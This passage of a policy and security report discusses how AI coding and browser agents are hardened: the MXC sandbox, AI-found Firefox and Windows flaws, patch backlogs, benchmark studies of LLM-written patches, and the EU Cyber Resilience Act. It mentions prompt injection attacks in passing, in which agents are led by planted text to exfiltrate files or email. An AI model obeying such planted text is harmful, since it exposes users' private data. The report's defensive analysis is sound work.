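The preview was far from finished. According to a report relayed by InfoQ (2026), Microsoft warned developers in its documentation not to treat MXC profiles as security boundaries yet. Some policies were too permissive, and filtering of outgoing network traffic did not yet work, the report said. The lack of network filtering matters most for prompt injection, since an agent that can read private files and reach any address can send those files to an attacker.

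MXC also protects only the agents that run inside it, whereas the Windows XP firewall covered old programs without any work from their developers. Companies will be able to require MXC isolation through Microsoft's management tools, and OpenClaw can already run inside it on Windows. On a home computer, protection depends mainly on whether the agent's developer has chosen to use MXC.

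## Vulnerabilities found by AI and the load on patching, 2026

Sandboxes and browsers have flaws of their own, and in 2026 AI systems began finding flaws in widely used software much faster than people had. How much this helps users depends on how fast anyone finds flaws, how fast vendors fix them, and how fast users install the fixes. Finding and fixing sped up sharply at Mozilla and Microsoft, but users were already taking longer to install fixes before then.

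### Firefox's record month

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that AI-written bug reports had until recently been mostly "unwanted slop". Anyone could easily prompt a model to find a problem, but maintainers then had to spend far longer establishing that it wasn't real.

Reports of bugs found by AI improved within a few months. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports over two weeks while testing Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs as a result, 22 of them security flaws. It then built its own harness and used it to run Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. The model had to write a test case that triggered the suspected flaw, and fuzzing tools ran the test. The harness could discard findings that didn't reproduce before a person spent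 time on them. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead told TechRadar that there were "almost no false positives" among the bugs that came through.

Mozilla fixed 258 security bugs in Firefox in all of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. The Decoder reports that 271 of the April bugs came from Mythos Preview's work on Firefox 150, along with about a third of another 111 that Mozilla found internally. That makes about 308, or 73% of the month's total. PPC Land reports that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla groups bugs it finds itself, so three CVE records covered 316 bugs in Firefox 150, and counting CVE records would miss most of the increase.

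Some of these bugs had been in the code for 15 to 20 years, so part of the April total consisted of old flaws that people had missed. People took years to work through OpenBSD's old flaws. If AI tools can work through Firefox's in months, its monthly totals should fall again, but they may stay high if each new model finds flaws that the last one missed. Mozilla also planned to check every new change to the code automatically, which would catch some flaws before release.

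### Larger Windows updates

Microsoft's monthly releases grew too, from 63 fixed vulnerabilities in November 2025 (Petri, 2025) to 84 in March 2026 (Petri, *Microsoft’s March 2026 Patch Tuesday Updates Fix 8 Critical Vulnerabilities*, 2026) and 208 in June (Petri, 2026). September's release set a record, according to CyberScoop. The counts cover all of Microsoft's products and vary from month to month, so they are a poor basis for estimating a growth rate.

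It's also unclear how much of the increase came from AI. Microsoft has a scanning system, MDASH, that coordinates more than 100 specialised agents. HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery* says MDASH had helped researchers find 16 new flaws in Windows networking and authentication by May, four of them critical. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), published in July, describes the system further but gives no totals. Models from several families debate whether a suspected flaw is real, and a second system then tries to prove it. Engineers receive only the findings that pass both steps.

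Microsoft told customers to expect more fixes in each release and presented the increase as evidence that defenders were improving. That is reasonable if attackers would otherwise have found the same flaws. Rescorla doubted that they would in 2004, when two people searching independently may rarely have found the same bug. Attackers can now run models similar to the defenders' on the same code, which strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws.

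Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop that AI was creating "larger haystacks" without finding more needles, because few of the patched flaws would ever affect most organisations. This view suits Tenable, which sells tools for deciding which flaws matter, but it may well be right. The number of fixes makes little difference to a home user, because one cumulative update installs all the Windows fixes together. A company that also runs Exchange and SQL Server has more separate products to test and restart.

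### How Microsoft checks AI-assisted fixes

Microsoft's engineers use AI to propose fixes that match the surrounding code and to look for related flaws elsewhere in Windows. AI also helps choose regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. People still review the code, and Microsoft then tests each update internally and through its Security Update Validation Program.

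If an update causes trouble after release, Microsoft can often undo the one change responsible and leave the rest of the update in place. It also offers companies an optional preview two weeks before each monthly release. The preview helps them find compatibility problems with new features, but it doesn't include the security fixes. Microsoft published no figures on how often AI-assisted fixes fail or cause new problems.

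### Installation falls behind

The best-known figures on patch installation come from an annual report on data breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon (2026). In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. Vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years.

Verizon also looked at how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. CyberScoop quotes the main results:

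| Measure | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of these flaws that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a complete fix | 32 days | 43 days |

If organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws, the median of 43 days presumably leaves out many that they never finished fixing, so the typical delay would be longer than 43 days. The median also isn't the half-life in the exposure formula, because it measures how long an organisation takes to finish patching, not how long it takes to patch half of its machines.

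Organisations fell behind even though they were patching more. Security Point Break (2026) reports that vulnerability instances (roughly, one flaw on one machine) rose from 296 million to 527 million, while the number fixed proactively rose by about 30%, to 63.7 million. The fixed share therefore fell from about 17% to 12%. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) compares the trend to a treadmill picking up speed. It is an account by Qualys, which supplied over a billion of the underlying records and sells products for managing vulnerabilities.

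Vulnerabilities found by AI in 2026 can't have caused this decline, because the report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026), before Firefox's record month and the larger Windows releases.

More patches will increase total exposure unless users install them faster. At the first section's average wait of about 20 days, a release with 63 fixes leaves each installation with about 1,270 flaw-days of exposure, and one with 208 fixes leaves about 4,200. To keep the total at its earlier level, the half-life would have to fall from 14 days to about four. Counting flaw-days overstates the extra danger, because an attacker often needs only one flaw and will ignore most of the others. But the calculation still suggests that faster installation is worth more now than in 2025.

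### Queues for reports and alerts

Smaller projects may struggle at an earlier stage. *Security Stagflation*, an essay by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, blames backlogs for the closure of two programmes that handled vulnerability reports. One belonged to cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the other was HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty.

A queue also formed at GitHub, which reviews security advisories for open-source software. After reviewing an advisory, GitHub can alert developers whose projects depend on the vulnerable code. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, counted 10,492 reviewed advisories published between January and 23 September 2026, compared with at most 3,693 in any full year from 2023 to 2025. For advisories that projects had first published on GitHub themselves, the median wait for review rose from 0.4 days in January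 to 41.4 days in September. Developers who rely on these alerts could therefore learn of a fix about six weeks after attackers could read about it.

### How good AI-written patches are

Vendors could clear these backlogs sooner if models wrote reliable patches. Three studies from 2026 tested whether they do.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, tested AI-written patches for 112 old bugs from 84 open-source projects. They checked whether each patch stopped the original crash, then ran the tests that the project's developers had added with their own fix. One bug crashed PHP, a programming language for websites, when a program asked for a range between a number and an empty list. The developers corrected the faulty check. A cruder patch that rejected every request not made up entirely of text would also stop the crash and pass all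 the older tests, but it would break valid requests that mix numbers and text. Only the developers' new test would reveal this.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that uses 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. On an older set of tasks, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the published fixes, which suggests that the models had memorised some of them. The researchers therefore moved each flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code. They chose flaws whose cause was in a different part of the code from the crash. A patch had to stop variations of the attack, pass the project's tests and give correct results on harmless input.

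*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), by the password-manager company 1Password, describes tests of LLMs on six recent flaws whose fixes required changes in several places. After excluding 400 attempts in which a model seemed to look up the real fix, 1Password had 6,080 patches to evaluate.

| Study | Model | Stopped the original crash | Passed the full evaluation |
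|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 97.7% | 56.8% |
| 1Password | ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 combined | – | 26.0% |

The studies used different flaws and standards, so the last column can't be used to rank the models. In the first study, newer models did better on both measures. Anthropic has since released Opus 5, which none of the three studies tested, so current models may do better than those tested. More computing alone doesn't seem to help much. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, the best agent's score rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

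The most common mistake among the patches in the second study was a point fix. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed the full evaluation, 41 only added a check near where the program had crashed.

1Password's lower figure of 26% for complete fixes partly reflects its choice of difficult flaws. Another 20.1% of the patches removed the vulnerability but wrongly changed how the program behaved, and 53.9% left the flaw open, introduced a new one, or both. Only about 4.5% of patches introduced a new vulnerability, according to the August figures reported in TechRadar's *Shock horror*. Correct guidance raised the share of complete fixes to 31%, while wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. Results varied widely among the six flaws, so the large number of patches makes the 26% look more precise than it is. 1Password has acknowledged criticism that its spending limits and default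 tools may have held the agents back.

An attempt at a patch in 1Password's tests cost $2.11 with ChatGPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. If both models succeeded 26% of the time, a complete patch would cost about $8 to $11 to generate, but somebody would still have to pick it out from about three bad ones. Anthropic told 1Password that checking patches had become the bottleneck, and recommended testing them by running the patched program, with human experts as final reviewers. This evidence seems to justify Microsoft's decision to keep people in code review.

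### AI products as targets and as tools

Developers could scan an agent's harness with the same tools, but there is little evidence that they do. Microsoft says that scanning teams across its product divisions share their findings, but doesn't name Copilot or any other AI product. Axios reports that Anthropic launched an automated code-testing tool, Claude Code Security, in February 2026, but the launch doesn't show that Anthropic uses the tool on Claude Code.

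Scanning may also work less well on harnesses than on browsers. Mozilla's system can test whether an input breaks Firefox. Meged's attacks on Anthropic's harness used only permitted commands, so a tool that looks for crashes would have missed them. A scanner would need information about what the harness is supposed to prevent. OpenClaw's repeated identity flaws seem better suited to scanning, because a tool that had found one could look for the same mistake in the code for the other 14 messaging services.

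There is more evidence that developers use agents to repair software in general. Segal and colleagues searched the histories of 7,643 projects for signs of AI use, such as a line crediting Claude as co-author, and matched them to the code changes that advisories cite. They found 469 advisories with such signs. Of these, 431 date from 2026, or 4.1% of that year's total, and the monthly share ranged from 6.4% to 9.9% between July and September. Developers credited an agent directly in 448 of the 469. Claude appeared in 306 of those, though this may partly be because some tools add a credit more consistently than others.

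The true share could be higher, because developers often leave out such credits or lose them when they combine several changes into one. But a credit doesn't show how much of the fix the agent wrote, and the cited change may be a test or a copy of the fix for an older version. The researchers removed 29 advisories because they had mistaken human contributors named Devin for the AI agent of that name.

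The AI-assisted changes often addressed kinds of flaws that also matter in agent harnesses. For example, path traversal, which lets an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, accounted for 10.7% of them, compared with 7.4% of other advisories from the same months. Segal and colleagues didn't sort the projects by type, so their results don't show how often AI vendors use agents to fix their own products. OpenClaw accounted for 629 of the 10,492 advisories in 2026, or 6%, more than any other project. One of 1Password's six test cases was a flaw in Gemini CLI, but 1Password's overall results don't show whether the models patched it better or worse than the other five.

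## Laws, regulators and buyers of AI products, 2024 to 2026

Vendors of AI agents have so far been largely free to choose their products' default settings. From 11 December 2027, a European law will require secure defaults in most software that companies supply for users to install. Legislators drafted the law before agents were common, so its effect on agents depends on how regulators interpret some general phrases. Employers and insurers have reacted sooner, but mostly to protect themselves.

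### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. It binds any company that markets such a product in the EU, wherever the company is based. Its requirements correspond fairly closely to the four tests of hardening:

| Test | What the manufacturer must do | What the law leaves open |
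|---|---|---|
| Flaws are fixed quickly | Repair vulnerabilities "without delay" | The number of days |
| Fixes reach installations | Turn on automatic security updates by default, where applicable | Users may postpone them or opt out |
| Defaults tighten | Ship a "secure by default configuration" | Which settings are secure |
| Recurring causes are removed | Limit the attack surface and the damage an incident can do | The design |

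Each manufacturer assesses its product's risks and documents how it applies these requirements. Two vendors of similar agents could therefore choose different defaults, though an authority can demand the assessment and challenge it.

Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. They may stop repairing an old version if users can move to the latest one without paying for it or for new equipment. This rule suits agents, which change every few weeks. Where feasible, manufacturers must also release security fixes separately from new features, so that users can install a fix without also accepting a looser default.

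The Act affects agents most clearly in how they are updated. In late 2025, Codex CLI only notified users of new versions, and OpenClaw's maintainers left their automatic updater off. A manufacturer covered by the Act would struggle to defend either choice after December 2027.

Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million, or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for companies with turnover above €600 million. In the earlier invented example, the vendor gained 10 by shipping early and bore 4 of the losses, so an expected fine of more than 6 would make it wait. If the chance of a fine is one in ten, the fine must exceed 60. A high maximum therefore does little to discourage early shipping if authorities rarely impose fines.

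### Reporting within 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. Suppose a vendor confirms such an attack at nine on the morning of Monday 5 October and releases a patch on 19 October:

1. By nine on Tuesday it must send an early warning to the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
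2. By nine on Thursday it must describe the flaw, the attack and any protective measures.
3. By 2 November, 14 days after the patch, it must send a final report.

The vendor must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, and a final report is due a month after the second notification.

The 14-day deadline runs from when a fix or workaround is available, so it doesn't limit how long the vendor takes to produce one. A vendor that took roughly 120 days, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, could still meet all three deadlines. The separate duty to repair flaws without delay starts only in December 2027.

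The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting deadline runs from when the vendor is reasonably certain that someone is exploiting the flaw in its own product. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a commentary by the security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, notes that published attack code does not trigger the deadline unless an attack has been observed. If Microsoft was right that only researchers had used EchoLeak, it would not have been reportable. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from cyberresilienceact.eu, adds that the reporting website opened without a field for when a vendor learned of an exploited flaw. An authority that wants to check whether a vendor met the deadline will have to ask for the company's records.

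The reporting duty also covers products that were on sale before the Act. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*, the duty continues after the vendor stops supporting a product.

It is less clear whether a successful prompt injection counts as a vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. This is broader than the CVE Program's rules, which ordinarily exclude ways around an imperfect filter. On a plain reading, a vendor that learns criminals are stealing email through planted text should report it. If regulators agree, they will receive reports of attacks that the CVE catalogue leaves out.

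### Installed agents and hosted services

The European Commission published guidance on the Act's scope on 27 July 2026. A year earlier, DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, had complained in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing solutions under the CRA* (2025) that manufacturers did not know which cloud services the Act covered. The Commission's guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

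The Act covers an agent that a company sells for installation on the user's computer. It also covers the vendor's own model, even if the model runs in a data centre, because the agent can't work without it. The Act treats remote data processing as part of the product if the product would lose a function without that processing and the manufacturer developed the software for it or had it developed.

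The third condition matters for agents that use another company's model. The model is a third-party component, and the agent's manufacturer must take reasonable care that it doesn't compromise the product. It is an open question how a small company could do this for a model it cannot inspect, but the company could at least restrict what the harness does with the model's output.

Addleshaw Goddard reports that browser extensions are covered too, which would include Claude in Chrome. Complete browsers, presumably including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, face stricter treatment because the Act lists them as "important" products. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product*, a law firm's guide, explains that browser makers may assess their own products only if they apply a recognised standard or certification scheme; otherwise an outside body must do it. As of July 2026, the EU had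 not recognised any standard for this purpose.

The list apparently has no category for coding agents, so a vendor could probably certify one without an outside assessor. This is odd, because the list includes baby monitors, and a coding agent can run any command on its owner's computer. The Commission can add categories.

A chatbot or agent that people use only through a website falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) points to a separate EU directive, NIS2, for such services. NIS2 requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to manage their security risks, but it regulates the organisation and doesn't require each product to have secure defaults.

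The Act will often cover some of a company's products and not others. It appears not to cover OpenAI's cloud version of Codex for someone who opens it in a browser, but it does cover Codex CLI. If a chatbot's phone app depends on the same servers as its website, the Act covers those servers because of the app. A vendor is unlikely to maintain two levels of security on one set of servers, so people who use only the website may also benefit.

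### Open-source agents

For free software, the main question is whether somebody makes money from it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, gives roughly these distinctions:

| Who publishes the free program | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| An individual who doesn't monetise it | Outside |
| An individual with free and paid versions | Manufacturer of the paid version only |
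| A company with free and paid versions | Manufacturer of the paid version, "steward" of the free one |
| Anyone who uses the free program to make money from another service | May be the manufacturer of the free program too |

A donation link doesn't make a project commercial unless users in practice have to donate to use the program. Selling optional technical support separately doesn't make it commercial either.

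A steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. It must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. If it helps develop the software, it must also report exploited flaws. It does not have to ship secure defaults, and the authorities cannot fine it.

An open licence therefore doesn't exempt Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, whose publishers use them to sell access to models. Ollama may not be exempt either, because its company also sells access to models on its own servers. Ray is harder to classify, because Anyscale could be a steward of the free version, or a manufacturer if authorities decide that it mainly brings customers to Anyscale's paid service.

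OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026 and announced that the project would move to a foundation with OpenAI's support. Financial support from a company doesn't by itself make free software commercial under the Act, and neither does development by a nonprofit that spends all its earnings on its aims. The foundation would probably be a steward at most, and could let OpenClaw keep running commands without a prompt or a sandbox by default. A company that sold its own version of OpenClaw would be a manufacturer and would have to justify those settings. The Act may therefore give the least protection to people who install the original program at home.

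### A known weakness and old installations

The Act also requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Every vendor of a browser agent knows that text planted in a web page sometimes manipulates the agent, so this requirement, taken literally, might prohibit browser agents.

Regulators are unlikely to go that far, because the requirement applies on the basis of the risk assessment and the Act requires security appropriate to the risks. Orrick reports that manufacturers may sell a product with some remaining risk if they have addressed it sufficiently. If the available measures are not enough, manufacturers may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For an email agent, that could mean preventing it from sending messages while it reads mail from strangers.

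Warnings alone will not satisfy the Act. SCHUTZWERK gives the example of a control system whose maker tells customers to use it only on trusted networks, an instruction that can't replace a login. Anyscale defended Ray's missing login in much the same way, and under this reading that defence would fail for a product the Act covers. The same objection might apply to Anthropic's advice to keep its Chrome extension away from financial accounts, though Anthropic could point to its classifier and its low measured attack rates.

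Products on the market before 11 December 2027 need to comply with the main duties only if the vendor later makes a "substantial modification", so many existing installations will be exempt. Further downloads of the same version don't count as new products. Even after such a modification, according to Orrick, the vendor doesn't have to bring the whole product into compliance.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an ordinary security patch usually isn't a substantial modification. Industry groups had worried that it might count as one. A vendor that had to repeat its assessment for every patch would have a reason to delay patches. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition welcomed changes that reduce the burden on routine fixes.

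Loosening a default is more likely to require a new assessment. If a vendor changed its agent in 2028 to stop asking before running certain commands, the change could add risks that the original assessment had not foreseen. The vendor would then have to reassess the product before shipping the change. No comparable requirement applied when OpenClaw's maintainers removed their prompts in April 2026.

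### The AI Act and voluntary guidance

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers cybersecurity, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the article's list of attacks suits agents poorly because it concentrates on tampering with data, models and inputs. An attacker can instead lead an agent through a series of steps that each look harmless. The article's general wording is broad enough to cover such an attack, but it gives developers little guidance on handling it.

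An amending law postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review in July 2026, they now start on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for others. Most coding and browser agents are not high-risk in ordinary use, so the article will not apply to them.

When both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act apply, a manufacturer that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, provided its declaration shows that it has reached the necessary level of protection. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) therefore advises agent providers not to treat compliance with the two laws as separate projects. Manufacturers must still meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements.

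Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, has 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, provide security updates, and test a major update as though it were a new model. The European standards body ETSI based its standard EN 304 223 on the code. Buyers can put the standard's requirements in a contract, but a vendor that follows it isn't presumed to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, because the EU hasn't recognised it for that purpose.

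American agencies have mostly been gathering information and writing advice, and none of this work obliges a vendor to change a default. In January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure AI agents, and a month later it began an initiative on agent standards. It has also been adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including agents. In December 2025, CISA and agencies from other countries advised operators of industrial equipment to keep people responsible for decisions that affect safety.

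The more prominent American measures of 2026 concern how companies manage dangerous capabilities, so a company could pass every audit and still ship a coding agent with its sandbox off. The Associated Press reported in September that six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulates the developers of the most powerful models.

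### Employers, insurers and bounties

Employers reacted to OpenClaw within weeks. In February 2026 Wired reported that a Meta executive had told his team to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. The South Korean companies Kakao, Naver and Karrot also restricted its use. China's industry ministry warned that poorly configured installations could expose users to attacks and urged organisations to check their logins and network exposure.

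Employers' bans on OpenClaw did not stop its maintainers from loosening their most important default two months later. OpenClaw is free, so a ban costs it no revenue, and a ban protects the employer's network without changing what home users install. In contrast, Gartner's advice in 2001 to leave Microsoft's web server threatened sales. Its advice in December 2025 that companies block AI browsers could matter more to OpenAI or Perplexity than the bans did to OpenClaw's maintainers, because both companies want business customers.

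Large buyers also send vendors security questionnaires before signing a contract. Universities in the United States use a shared one called HECVAT, which has included questions about AI since 2025. A vendor can often satisfy these buyers by adding a control for administrators and leaving the default unchanged. Microsoft did this with Office macros in 2016 and did not change the default until 2022. Claude Code's administrators can require its sandbox, but an individual programmer has to find the setting.

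Insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. These policies mainly cover injuries, damaged property and certain claims over advertising, so the exclusion matters little for losses from stolen passwords. Even a broader exclusion would first increase the customer's share of the loss. It would affect the vendor only if customers then demanded a safer product or compensation in the contract.

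OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty to $100,000 in March 2025. Bounties bring in reports of flaws, but they do little to fix weak default settings, because a vendor that considers a setting intended has no reason to pay for a report about it.

### What came before each change of default

| Change | What preceded it | Reason the vendor gave |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft turned Recall off by default, June 2024 | Beaumont's findings and public criticism | Feedback from customers |
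| PyTorch restricted what model files can run, January 2025 | Sabotage with planted code at ByteDance | Better security |
| OpenClaw stopped obeying unknown senders, January 2026 | No widely reported attack | Agents could be open to anyone |
| OpenClaw stopped asking before commands, April 2026 | Employers' bans and hundreds of advisories | Prompts are a nuisance to a trusted owner |
| OpenClaw stopped blocking dangerous plugins, by July 2026 | Malicious skills on ClawHub | None in its documentation |
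| Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, August 2026 | Its own tests of how people answer prompts | People approve prompts without reading them |
| Anyscale turned on Ray's login, from version 2.59 | Attacks since 2023 and a disputed CVE record | When it first added the login, to make secure defaults the norm |

None of the developers cited a law as the reason for these changes. Three of the four clear improvements followed public criticism or a known attack, and the maintainers made the fourth on their own initiative. However, the EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, so PyTorch's developers and Anyscale could have known about it when they made their changes. Companies also have little reason to say that they hardened a product because a regulator would soon have required it.

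The two OpenClaw changes from April and July 2026 suggest that attacks and criticism do not reliably lead to stricter defaults. The maintainers faced plenty of both, but they also had users who wanted an agent that would work overnight.

### The cases for regulation and for market pressure

The best argument for relying on the market is that it can act faster than legislators. Microsoft reversed Recall's default in 18 days, while the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act will start more than five years after the Commission proposed it in September 2022. That was before ChatGPT was released, and a detailed rule written then would not have covered sandboxes for agents. Legislators avoided that problem by writing general requirements, but vendors have to guess what these mean until standards and decisions accumulate.

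Market pressure probably worked on Recall because anyone could understand the danger of a searchable record of their screen. This pressure is weaker when a hijacked agent harms people who never chose it, such as the colleagues whose messages it forwards. Like the owners of the websites that Mirai attacked, those people can't influence the manufacturer by refusing to buy, because they weren't its customers.

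A legal minimum also helps a careful vendor compete. If one company turns on a sandbox that breaks some tasks, programmers may move to a rival that leaves it off. A rule that binds both companies removes part of the rival's advantage. This depends on equal enforcement, and Britain's law on connected devices had led to no publicly known fine by the end of 2024.

The costs are harder for small developers to bear, because a large vendor can spread the risk assessment, documentation and testing over millions of users. Suppose a developer sells a small agent tool to 500 people for €10 each and spends two hours a month on its security for five years. That is 120 hours, or €6,000 at €50 an hour, against €5,000 in sales. The developer could shorten the support period only if people were likely to stop using the tool sooner. The Act gives small companies little relief. Authorities can't fine them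 for missing the 24-hour deadline, but the other duties remain.

Volunteers are better protected, since an individual who gives a program away is outside the Act. But this exemption gives a maintainer a reason not to charge, even if the income would have paid for security work. Open-source projects may also receive more reports, because manufacturers that find a flaw in a free component must tell whoever maintains it. Under the final guidance, manufacturers should use the project's own reporting channel and needn't report a flaw the maintainers already know about. They must also share any fix they have written, which helps an overloaded project more than another report does.
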